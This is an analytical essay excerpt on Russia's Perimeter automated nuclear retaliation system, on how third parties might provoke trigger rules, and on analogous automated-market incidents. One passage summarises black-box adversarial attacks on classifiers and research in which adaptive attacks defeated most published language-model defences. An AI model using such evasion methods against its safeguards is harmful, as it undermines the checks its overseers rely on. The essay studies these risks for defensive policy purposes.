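*system activated* and *explosions detected* and *leadership silent* → launch order.

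A small crew checks the conditions before the order goes out. David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that three or four duty officers would sit in a buried globe with a checklist of three conditions. Command rockets then broadcast the order to the missile fields during a flight of about half an hour, and the missiles launch without any action by their local crews.

In a test on 13 November 1984, the Soviet Union launched two missiles 40 minutes apart. American intelligence tracked both and saw nothing unusual, but in Blair's account the first was a command rocket that passed a launch order to the second.

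### How automatic it is

Accounts disagree most about the crew. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". The Roanoke Times (1993) reported that some American intelligence officials doubted him, but Stephen Meyer, an MIT expert on the Russian military, found the account "quite credible". Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said his instinct was that the Russians would not do such a thing, but that it would be unwise to rule it out.

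Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), he published a 1985 Central Committee document in which Oleg Belyakov complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Leaders would have switched on the proposed system in a crisis and told the adversary. Belyakov would have had little reason to complain if such a system were already running. Podvig describes Perimeter as a way of getting launch orders through when other links have failed, and says it has no automatic response. In his 2025 paper, he adds that the automatic mode never won enough support among Soviet leaders and that the command system never operated in it. But he says nobody outside knows how much freedom the reserve crew would have.

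The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since both put people in the bunker. If those officers can assess the situation and refuse to launch, the Soviet Union only moved a human decision underground. If they instead check three conditions and launch when all are met, they are carrying out a trigger rule by hand, and a third party can cause a launch just by meeting those conditions. Barrett's version falls in between, with an operator who makes the final decision but has almost no information except the system's own readings.

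Perimeter's present state is uncertain too. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the Russian defence ministry says the system was introduced in 1986, and that the commander of the rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on combat duty. Its capabilities are secret, though Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed claim that its central software uses artificial intelligence. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, finds that Russian military and political circles seem to agree that people should keep full control of nuclear decisions, but still debate whether to automate parts of early warning and nuclear command.

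The fully automatic version is worth examining even if Russia doesn't have it, because Soviet officials seriously proposed it and another state could build it.

### What the conditions leave out

If Perimeter's conditions are met, that is evidence that something terrible has happened to Russia, but not of who did it. Two bombs of the same yield produce much the same flash, shock and pressure wave, whoever built them. Their debris may differ, but analyzing it would take too long to help.

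Ron Rosenbaum asked in Slate in 2007 whether an accidental or terrorist explosion in Russia could set off the system and send missiles at a country that had nothing to do with it. Barrett's scenario shows one way this might happen. Russia and the United States are in a crisis, and Russian leaders have secretly activated the system. Apocalyptic terrorists explode a nuclear weapon near Washington, and two minutes later another goes off in the Moscow region. The second blast registers on the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. The official in the bunker sees that all the conditions are met. He has an hour in which he can launch at the United States, and he doesn't know about the explosion near Washington.

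News of the explosion in Washington would probably change his mind, because an American government attacking Russia would not have bombed its own capital. Anyone who heard about both explosions would suspect a third party. The rule has no input for that news, so it gives the same result either way.

A fixed trigger rule also has no input for the pattern of the attack. An American strike meant to disarm Russia would involve many warheads, and early-warning radars would probably have tracked them. A single explosion with no missile tracks looks more like terrorism or an accident. Podvig cites a Soviet missile expert's recollection that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident. A rule based only on whether explosions have occurred would treat that case and a full-scale attack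 alike.

A deliberate American strike, an unauthorised launch by one officer and an accident with one of Russia's own warheads call for different responses, but all three could produce the same sensor readings. Schelling wanted governments to have time to check the origin of accidents and mischief before they decided anything, and a fixed trigger rule removes that step.

Forged evidence can trigger a fixed rule without any malfunction. Zatsepina, writing about AI in nuclear decisions, argues that the danger of inadvertent escalation comes from systems that work as intended but misinterpret signals. In a launch like the one in Barrett's scenario, all of Perimeter's sensors would have reported correctly.

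### Chance errors and deliberate ones

Redundancy, which means requiring several sensors to agree, works very well against chance, as an invented example shows. Suppose three independent sensors each give a false sign of attack once in every 1,000 checks. The probability that all three do so in the same check is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion. A system that made one check a minute would go about 1,900 years, on average, between such errors.

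If a forger can deceive each sensor independently with probability 0.3, the probability that he deceives all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, which is 27 million times the probability that all three agree by chance. A fourth sensor would make agreement by chance a thousand times rarer, but would reduce the forger's probability of success only to about 0.008.

If all three sensors report through one data link, the forger can attack the link instead. If his probability of success there is also 0.3, he deceives the whole system with probability 0.3, and the second and third sensors add no protection against him.

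Shared equipment has caused false alarms. American and Russian warning systems check satellite data against radar data because the two kinds of sensor tend to fail for different reasons, but Barrett points out that this check can't catch an error that arises somewhere else. In 1979 a training tape played on the computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, and seemed to show a large Soviet attack. A faulty computer chip there produced another false warning the next year. Podvig recounts that in 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed missiles coming from China, and every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, received the same alarm because their information all came from that one computer.

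A retaliation system also has to work after an attack has destroyed some of its parts, so a designer might require only two of the three sensors to agree. In the example, this raises the probability of a chance error to about three in a million, which may still seem tolerable. The forger's probability of success rises from 0.027 to 0.216, because he now has to fool only two sensors.

He may also be able to try again. At 0.027 per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 25 attempts is

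1 − 0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.50.

With a single shared link, two attempts are enough to give him about even odds.

This assumes that nobody notices the failures. If half of the attacker's failed attempts expose him and end the campaign, his overall probability of success is only about 5 per cent, however many attempts he plans. The system's owner therefore has a strong reason to investigate every time one sensor reports an attack and the others do not. If the system discards these partial matches, the owner loses that protection.

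Nobody has published a measurement of the chance of deceiving a sensor, and for a nuclear warning network it may be far lower than 0.3. At 0.01 per sensor, the forger would deceive all three only once in a million attempts. That is still a thousand times more likely than agreement by chance, but 25 attempts would give him only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of success. Redundancy therefore helps against forgers too, but the one-in-a-billion figure, which engineers can estimate from the record of past faults, does not measure safety against someone who is trying to cause the error.

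A forger can also choose when to act. Suppose leaders activate the system only during crises, on three days a year. A random fault has less than a 1 per cent chance of falling on one of those days, but a third party who follows the news can wait for a crisis. He may still not know for certain that the system is on.

Meteorites are another example of the same difference between chance events and deliberate ones. Barrett cites an estimate that about one asteroid a year explodes in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 20 kilotons of TNT, roughly that of an early atomic bomb. If these explosions are spread evenly over the Earth, one will happen within 100 kilometres of Moscow about every 16,000 years on average. The designer of a trigger rule can reasonably accept that risk, but can't use the estimate to predict how often someone might bring a bomb to Moscow.

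### The case for strict conditions

A defender of automation could answer that the rule's conditions exclude almost every forger, not only hoaxers. The man who alarmed Pakistan's government in 2008 needed only a telephone, but a third party trying to satisfy Perimeter's reported rule with real events would need a nuclear explosion in the right part of Russia. The explosion would have to come when Russian leaders had already activated the system, and the leadership would then have to fall silent. If the rule required several explosions, one stolen bomb would not be enough. The third party would need a small arsenal, which leaves only the seven nuclear-armed states other than Russia and the United States, all of which would risk losing their own cities.

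In the earlier payoff example, the group with little to lose needed at least a 6 per cent chance of starting a war for an attempt to be worthwhile. Hardly any group could expect a chance that high if it first had to obtain several nuclear weapons and get them to Moscow.

Strict automation could even make human leaders harder to provoke. Barrett reports a view, which he traces to Blair, that Perimeter may be less dangerous than launching on warning. Leaders who trust the system to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to fire on a doubtful alarm. Barrett suggests that Perimeter's most important audience may have been Soviet generals, who might otherwise have pressed for an early launch. Podvig's account of Soviet planning fits this. One document suggests that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought that these could still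 destroy 80 targets in the United States. A force that expected to retaliate with its surviving weapons could wait for explosions before firing, which is close to Schelling's own remedy.

The argument is convincing when applied to hoaxers, and probably to most groups without a nuclear weapon, but it is weaker when applied to a third party that has one.

Requiring more explosions before the system retaliates weakens deterrence. The system is meant to retaliate for an attack on the leadership, which might take only a few weapons. Blair's 2014 article describes secret American studies which concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could destroy the American leadership and its means of sending launch orders. If the leadership in Moscow is similarly vulnerable, a rule that requires ten explosions could fail to trigger retaliation for such an attack. Designers therefore have a reason to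 set the number low. The published accounts of Perimeter don't give a number, but in Barrett's analysis a single apparent explosion near Moscow could be enough.

A bomb in the capital may also set off the sensors and cut off the leadership at the same moment, so the two conditions are not independent evidence. Suppose the links to the bunker fail in 95 of every 100 full-scale American attacks and in 50 of every 100 cases where a lone bomb explodes in Moscow. Losing contact would then raise the odds of a full-scale attack, compared with a lone bomb, by a factor of only 1.9. Requiring loss of contact is a good check against a faulty sensor, which would not cut the telephone lines, but it does little to guard against a third party with a real bomb.

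Barrett also worries that a third state, such as China, could combine nuclear explosions with an attack on communications. The system would take that combination as evidence of an American strike. He hopes that Russia's leaders and the system's operators would consider this possibility, but a fully automatic version would have no operators to do so. The third state would have to hide its role, so it could not simply fire missiles from its own territory.

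The rule responds to sensor readings, so third parties without a bomb might try to forge them. They would have to fake signs of an explosion in several kinds of sensor, and there would also have to be a real or apparent loss of contact. The system's network is separate from the internet. Barrett argues that it is still vulnerable, but he gives no case of anyone deceiving it.

### Warning data and explosions

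A rule that automated launch on warning would act on satellite and radar data instead of explosions.

| | Rule that acts on warning data | Rule that acts on explosions and lost contact |
|---|---|---|
| What a third party would need | False data, or a real launch that looks like an attack | Nuclear weapons, or false data from the explosion sensors and a break in communications |
| Time for anyone to check | Minutes | About an hour in Barrett's scenario |
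| Likely mistake | Retaliating for an attack that never happened | Retaliating for a real attack against the wrong country |

Better sensors can help to prevent the first mistake, but they do much less to prevent the second.

Soviet engineers automated part of the warning stage, and Ryabikhin writes that they sought "maximum automation" in producing warning messages. They had planned a visual channel so that operators of the satellite system could assess what the satellites detected, but later removed it. The chief designers argued that highly qualified specialists write the decision algorithm and others test and improve it, while an operator has less training and may be upset or tired. This argument is reasonable for accidental errors, which testing can reveal. It is less reassuring about forgery, because a forger would look for a case that the specialists had not thought to test.

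Russia's published doctrine now allows launch on warning. The 2020 version mentions reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version adds data on a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig thinks these passages may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, partly because their radars would have detected incoming missiles too late. He believes the basic procedure has not changed.

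Perimeter depends partly on warning data, because leaders would normally send the preliminary command in response to an alarm. A third party could not launch anything by faking an alarm, but it might persuade the leaders to activate the system. Explosions and communications silence would then be enough for a launch. No known false alarm has led Soviet or Russian leaders to activate the system.

### A target chosen in advance

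A retaliation system also needs a target. In Barrett's account, Perimeter's operator decides only whether to launch at the United States. Fixing the target in advance means deciding who is responsible for an attack before it takes place.

This makes a third party's work easier, because he no longer has to plant evidence against anyone. In the earlier example, C wanted a defender to strike A. When the machine acted on evidence, C's attack was worth 0.3 to him through the harm to A, and it added 0.2 to his own risk of retaliation. If the machine instead strikes A after every attack, regardless of evidence, the attack is worth 0.5 to C and adds nothing to his risk of retaliation by the machine. He would have to fear only survivors who worked out what he had done.

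Always retaliating against the most likely attacker becomes less reliable if the threat deters that attacker, because a larger share of the remaining attacks then comes from others. Deterrence undermined the signals in the model of uncertain attribution in the same way. Suppose that, without the machine, the United States would attack Russia in 10 of every 10,000 crises and all other countries together would attack in one. Retaliation against the United States would then hit the wrong country once in eleven attacks. If the machine cuts the American figure to one, Russia suffers far fewer attacks, but half of them come from someone else. That share could rise further if outsiders knew where the missiles would go.

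American commanders with delegated authority worked under conditions much like Perimeter's. The conditions Blair lists are loss of communications with national authorities and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. A commander in that position might have little more information than the machine would, but he could at least consider more than one suspect or decide not to fire.

A more flexible system could choose its target based on evidence of who attacked. Ryabikhin writes that Russia's newer command system can assign targets to some modern missiles in flight, so the choice need not be final before launch. A third party would then have to forge evidence of the attack's origin, which is harder than only causing an explosion, but could direct the retaliation at any country it was able to imitate. A third party that wanted Russia to fight China could not use a system permanently aimed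 at the United States.

The designers could also require the system to have tracked missiles from the target country's territory. A bomb in a truck would then no longer set it off. But an American submarine attack wouldn't set it off either if the radars missed it or the rule counted only launches from land, and Russia would have to rely on any surviving commanders to retaliate.

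## Why trigger rules are hard to keep secret

A third party who wants to satisfy a trigger rule has to know, or guess, what the rule is. Keeping the rule secret would undermine deterrence, because a threat deters only people who have heard of it. To make automatic retaliation believable, a government has to explain what would set the system off and why nobody could stop it. A third party can use the same explanation to work out what to imitate.

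### The disclosure dilemma

*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) lists six qualities that Kahn wanted in a deterrent. At least three depend on what the enemy knows. A deterrent can't frighten or persuade an enemy who is unaware of it, and the enemy won't think it inexorable without some idea of how it works. Demonstrating that it is inexorable reveals the most, because the owner has to convince the enemy that no official can lose his nerve and switch the system off, and that its sensors will detect an attack and survive it.

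The more elaborate version of Kahn's Doomsday Machine is the extreme case of disclosure, because it has a published list of forbidden acts. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine's reprint of the 1960 text, calls the list a "Criminal Code" for the Soviets. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush out a machine and a code of their own, and thought the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine. He did not mention other readers, but anyone who wanted both powers destroyed could search the American code for the act that was easiest to commit in the Soviets' name.

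Stanley Kubrick borrowed the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) from Kahn, according to Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn's former RAND colleague, in a book excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW. In the film, the Soviets have installed the machine but not yet told anyone. A single bomb sets it off, dropped by an American aircraft that a commander sent without the president's permission. Dr. Strangelove complains that the whole point of such a machine "is lost, if you keep it a secret", in the exchange quoted by Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The Soviet ambassador replies that the premier was going to announce it at the Party Congress on Monday.

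The joke is about deterrence, but the plot also shows that people can trigger a rule without knowing about it. The commander might have kept his bombers at home if he had known about the machine. Disclosing a rule discourages everyone who wants to avoid a world war, including most potential troublemakers, and helps only the few who want one.

The enemy also doesn't need to know every detail to be deterred from a large attack. He only has to believe that the system exists, would survive and would respond, whether Kahn's machine waits for three explosions or five. The owner can keep that number secret with little loss of deterrence, unless the enemy suspects that it is high and plans a smaller attack to stay below it. Knowing the number would help a third party, but he can do without it if he can prepare more explosions than he is likely to need.

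In a radio interview published by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson gave three reasons why Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret. They were so secretive that they did not tell their own arms negotiators about it. Disclosure would also have given the Americans a better chance to "disable, or trick it, or destroy it". Finally, the leaders had built the system mainly to restrain themselves from launching on a doubtful alarm, and Strangelove's complaint does not apply to that purpose because a secret system can serve it.

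The United States told the Soviets about the airborne command post it kept flying around the clock. People on board would still have had to order any retaliation, so the announcement did not reveal a rule that anyone could satisfy to trigger a launch.

### How Perimeter became public

Perimeter went into service in January 1985, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* by the exiled Russian opposition figure Khodorkovsky (2026). Less than nine years later, in October 1993, Blair described it in the New York Times. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and some of the people who had designed and run the system were willing to talk.

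After Blair's Russian sources explained the 1984 missile test, the old American tracking record of it became evidence of how the system worked. A government trying to keep a secret therefore also has to consider data that outsiders have already recorded and may understand later.

The Independent reported the next day that other specialists thought Blair's theory unlikely but by no means impossible. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson told the former CIA director James Woolsey about the system years later, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that". A leak like this gives a third party much of the information an official announcement would, but it deters less because the government has not confirmed it.

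Leaks can also be wrong. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that former Soviet officials contradicted one another when a Pentagon contractor interviewed them for a study finished in 1995. General Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but abandoned them as too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the Soviets had deployed one for use only in crises. Yarynich, Blair's source, later stressed that people in a protected command post made the final decision. A third party who read all these accounts would know roughly what the trigger conditions were and what kinds of sensor were involved, but not whether a machine or an officer would act on them.

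### Other ways a rule gets out

Building a military facility requires supplies, and suppliers keep records of the orders. For *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch collected more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database, although the authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access. The documents included thousands of orders for Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. The military's purchases for the bunker between 2018 and 2024 included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

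These orders are strong evidence of a large building project but reveal little about the trigger rule. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) objects to the word "reactivated" because Russia had never switched the system off, and he sees no sign that the work changed how it operates.

The best clue to the trigger rule came from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who had helped build the system. He wrote in a veterans' newspaper that it could now work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky takes this to mean that once leaders have chosen the automatic mode, no officer needs to approve the launch. Podvig answers that this option already existed in the 1980s. Khalin was apparently proud of his work, and secrecy rules cannot entirely stop retired engineers from talking about work they are proud of.

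Officials also disclose information, sometimes unintentionally. In 2016 the commander of Russia's missile forces said he had twelve divisions. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2016) worked out that eleven had combat missiles and the twelfth had Perimeter's command missiles.

After Danwatch's report, Russian state media repeated the findings instead of denying them. Yesina (2026), in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, described Perimeter as a means of deterrence. Mikhail Khodarenok, a military commentator, told the state broadcaster Vesti that an enemy could never escape retaliation by paralysing Russia's leaders. To make that threat, he had to restate the trigger conditions, which Tyulyubaeva's report of the interview (2026) gives as no contact with the leadership and "a series" of nuclear strikes on Russian territory. "A series" might mean that one explosion is not enough, or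 it might be a loose phrase from a man who does not speak for the missile forces.

Espionage is harder to assess because successful spies stay unknown. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold cipher material to Moscow for about 17 years before his arrest in 1985. An intelligence service with a similar source inside a nuclear command system would learn far more than it could from the press.

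Outsiders can also try to infer a system's rules by watching how it reacts, as traders have done with one another's algorithms. This reveals little about a launch rule, which has never triggered a launch and may usually be off. When an asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013 with the energy of several hundred kilotons of TNT, no missiles were launched, but observers could not tell whether the system had rejected the signal or was inactive. They can learn more from the steps before launch, such as changes in radio traffic or in the readiness of missile units, because those happen in exercises and crises.

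The longer a rule stays in use, the more chances somebody has to reveal it. If the chance of a serious leak were 5 per cent a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in 40 years would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would be about a third. Kahn described a similar problem in arms control, where the people who draft a treaty must foresee every method of cheating years ahead. In a passage quoted by Wohlstetter, he wrote that the cheat "has the lifetime of the agreement to work out his countermeasures".

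### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers long ago stopped relying on secret designs. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured a complete description of it. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should be secret. A modern key may have 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Everyone can study the design, so experts find its weaknesses early. Someone who knows the design but not the key still can't read the messages.

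Part of an automated retaliation system can meet this standard. Leaders can activate the system with a coded message, and even an outsider who knows the whole procedure can't forge that message without the code. A code can protect the launch order in the same way.

The conditions in between, by contrast, are events in the world, such as explosions and silence, that anyone with the means can cause. A real attacker will not identify himself with a secret code, so the designer cannot require proof that a true enemy would supply and an impostor could not.

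The system's owner could keep a number secret, such as how many explosions the rule requires, but this would give little protection. If the number lies between one and ten, a third party who can produce ten explosions will meet the rule without knowing the number. A published rule is protected by the difficulty of meeting it. If the rule required fifty explosions and the tracks of fifty missiles from one country's territory, the owner could publish it and still be safe from nearly everyone except someone who could falsify the sensor data. But a rule that strict would not trigger retaliation for a small attack on the capital.

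### Rules that a machine has learned

A state might instead train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort inputs into categories, here "attack" and "no attack". No engineer writes the rule it learns, and even its designers may be unable to state it. This appears to offer a kind of secrecy, since a defector can't reveal a rule he doesn't know.

Outsiders can copy a classifier without knowing how it works. They send it inputs, record its answers and train a substitute to give the same answers. They then look for inputs that the substitute gets wrong. Many of these also fool the original, because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues demonstrated this on a commercially hosted classifier of handwritten digits in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They knew nothing about its internals,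 but it misread 84 per cent of the images they had altered to fool their substitute.

Defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), tested twelve published defences for language models, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. They adjusted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the twelve more than 90 per cent of the time.

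These results apply only partly to nuclear warning systems. The attackers could try many inputs and see the outputs, but the public cannot query a warning system. A forger would also have to make physical sensors produce the misleading input, which is much harder than editing an image file.

A forger might not need to query the system if he could build a similar one. Nobody has sensor records of a large nuclear attack, so designers would have to train the classifier mostly on simulations, and another state's scientists could simulate the same physics. Zatsepina warns that secrecy around past nuclear crises leaves gaps in the data, and that an AI system's recommendations may be biased without anyone knowing about those gaps. The classifier's owner would not know which harmless events it mistakes for an attack, and a forger with a good copy could search for them.

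A thief could also steal the trained model, which is a computer file. Yarynich could describe Perimeter's conditions in outline, but a stolen model would contain the whole rule, including mistakes its owner had not discovered. Keeping the design secret is therefore at least as important for a learned rule as for a written one, and Kerckhoffs advised against depending on a secret design.

### What the remedies cost

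An owner who can't rely on a secret design still has several ways to make it less useful to a third party.

| Remedy | Cost in deterrence | Cost in reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the system but hide its conditions | The enemy may look for an attack too small to trigger it | Fewer experts can check the rule for mistakes |
| Retaliate only with some probability | The threat is weaker, especially in a crisis | The system may ignore a real attack |
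| Change the conditions regularly | Little, if the enemy believes every version would respond | Each change can introduce new faults |
| Authenticate the sensor data | Little | Damaged equipment may fail the check |
| Activate the system only in a crisis | A surprise attack in calm times meets no automatic response | The system depends on someone activating it in time |

Announcing the system while hiding its trigger conditions is close to what Russia does now, and it fits the deliberate ambiguity that Zatsepina associates with Russian nuclear doctrine. This approach works best against a third party with only one bomb, which could not try again if it guessed the conditions wrong.

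Random retaliation can deter both third parties and rival states, at least in calm times. In the earlier payoff example, the group with little to lose had a 30 per cent chance of starting a war when retaliation was automated, and needed at least 6 per cent to break even. If the system uses a lottery to respond only 15 per cent of the time when its rule is satisfied, the group's chance falls to 4.5 per cent and it no longer gains by trying. Any response rate above 10 per cent deters a rival state that would gain 100 from a first strike without retaliation and lose 1,000 if retaliation came. Rates between 10 and 20 per cent therefore deter both. Kahn similarly suggested that a small risk of utter destruction might deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage.

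This can fail in a crisis. If the rival fears that it is about to be attacked, striking first may be worth 300 to it, and deterring it would then take a rate above 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, the group again comes out ahead, by 3. The owner could not find a rate that deterred both the rival and the group, and a crisis is when a third party would choose to act. The owner would also have to persuade the rival that the lottery was real, and explain to his citizens why a machine might start a nuclear war by drawing a number.

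Changing the trigger conditions limits how long a leak stays useful. But every version of the rule has to respond to a real attack, so a third party who can imitate one closely will satisfy any version. Changing the conditions therefore mostly stops forgers who would fake only the signals that the leaked version requires.

Authentication uses cryptography to prove that a reading came from the right sensor and that nobody altered it on the way. This is a strong defence against someone who breaks into the data link, but not against a real bomb or a trick that fools the sensor itself, because the sensor will then send an authentic report. Authentication can also block genuine warnings. If an attack leaves each of three sensors with a 90 per cent chance of passing the check, and the rule requires all three to pass, the system will fail to respond about 27 per cent of the time.

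Activating the system only in a crisis does the most to prevent accidents, because the system is off nearly all the time. It is also the remedy closest to actual practice. The Soviet proposal of 1985 called for notifying the adversary, which would have solved the Strangelove problem of a deterrent nobody knows about, but a third party who learned of the notice would have known when to act. If the leaders kept quiet, an enemy who noticed the preparations might mistake them for the start of an attack.

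The decision to activate the system then needs protection. Podvig recounts that in the 1970s the Soviet missile forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. He worries less about the officer in the bunker than about automating this earlier stage, where someone assesses the warning data and decides whether to send the command. If a state automated that step as well, a forger could both activate the system and trigger it.

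## Automated responses that outsiders have already provoked

No third party is publicly known to have provoked an automated nuclear system. But outsiders have provoked automated systems in financial markets and computer networks, where programs react to headlines, orders or traffic faster than anyone can check them. These cases show how a false input triggers a response and what stops it.

### False headlines

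On 23 April 2013, hackers broke into the Associated Press's Twitter account and, at 1:07 p.m. New York time, posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, the main American share indexes lost 1 per cent within minutes, and Reuters estimated the S&P 500's loss at $136.5 billion. Associated Press (2013) reports that oil prices and government bond yields also fell, and that these markets were back near their earlier levels by about 1:13.

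Trading programs probably did some of the selling. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) explains that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold news in a tagged form that these programs could process directly. A program might, for instance, sell shares whenever a trusted source reported an attack on the government. Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* cites a Wall Street Journal report that programs scanning the news processed the tweet as genuine. According to a summary of later research from the University at Buffalo (2015), many analysts blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, but nobody knows for sure what caused the fall. Many people saw the tweet too, since users retweeted it 4,000 times in under five minutes.

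People ended the hoax. The Washington Times (2013) reports that the agency's White House correspondent told reporters at the daily briefing that hackers had taken over the account, and the president's spokesman said he had just been with Obama, who was fine. The S&P 500 closed up 1 per cent that day, according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013).

DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the fake message never appeared on the agency's news wire, so a program that checked the wire before selling would have ignored the tweet. But if the news is true, a firm that waits for the wire sells after its rivals have pushed the price down. That gives it a reason to skip the check, much as a government that fears a first strike has a reason not to wait for better evidence.

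A larger swing came on 7 April 2025, when share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs and a false headline said the White House was considering a 90-day pause. The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m., then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41 after the White House denied the story, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. The headline was apparently a false alarm rather than a forgery. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traces it to one person's misreading of a comment by Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser. A forger could have spread a false story the same way.

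The market's reaction then helped make the story believable. According to a news report that Axios linked to, CNBC mentioned the claim on air while trying to explain why shares were rising. Reuters then published the headline and cited CNBC, as Michigan Public (2025) recounts. Anyone who checked would have found a rising market, a television report and a news agency headline that all seemed to confirm the story, but all three resulted from the same mistake. Two days later the president did announce a pause. Interactive Brokers reports that the announcement moved prices sharply enough to trigger the futures exchange's automatic trading pauses several times. A firm that had responded to the false headline by programming its systems to ignore such reports would have missed the real one.

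### Spoof orders and the flash crash of 2010

Trading programs also react to an exchange's order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. If offers to sell far outweigh offers to buy, a program may treat this as a sign that the price will fall, and sell. A spoofer exploits this by placing large orders that he intends to cancel.

Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, did this for years with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), a statement from the American futures regulator, describes his method. A program placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, and moved them as the market moved, so that almost nobody could accept them. The orders gave other traders a false impression of heavy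 selling pressure, and Sarao traded at the distorted prices. He admitted to successfully manipulating the price on at least twelve days between 2010 and 2014.

On one of those days, 6 May 2010, his program ran for more than four hours, and its orders, worth between $170 million and just over $200 million, made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the order book. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US share trading regulator, testified that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes that afternoon and then regained 543 in about a minute and a half (Schapiro, 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*).

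The evidence that one man with a false input crashed the American stock market is weak. The court order makes the smaller claim that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, and he agreed to it in a settlement. He also cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-mini book and judged it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing caused the crash. Using data from 34 trading days, they estimated that fake orders of his usual size would move the price by at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds (a basis point is a hundredth of 1 per cent). The market fell about 500 basis points, roughly 37,000 times as much. The order book had been similarly lopsided on several days in April and early May without a crash.

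An average over many days can miss a rare tipping point, and Aldrich and colleagues concede that they can't rule one out. Some programs may have been monitoring for this kind of imbalance and may have driven other, already nervous traders out of the market. They argue that even then, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the result.

Regulators put more weight on a program that a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, was using to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program's rule was to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-frequency traders were raising it by passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. The program therefore sold faster into a market with few real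 buyers. This happened without anyone having to deceive the program, though someone who knew the rule could have tried to inflate the volume on purpose.

The E-mini stopped falling after the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the halt alone caused the recovery. Share trades had been reaching a public data feed late, and the recovery also came soon after the feed began to label them as delayed. Traders may have returned because they could see which prices were out of date.

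Exchanges then cancelled trades in 286 securities made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares had sold for a penny because a program had accepted a placeholder bid that nobody expected to be used. Schapiro told Congress that automated systems "follow their coded logic regardless of outcome", and that a person would probably have stopped such sales.

### A weather sensor in Paris

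The market cases involved false messages or orders, but a suspected fraud in April 2026 involved a physical sensor, which makes it closer to forged evidence in a warning system. Customers of Polymarket, an online betting market, were betting on the daily temperature in Paris, as measured at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the readings jumped and quickly fell back, and a handful of new accounts won large bets, according to DL News. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made thousands of dollars and that suggested explanations included a hair dryer and a lighter.

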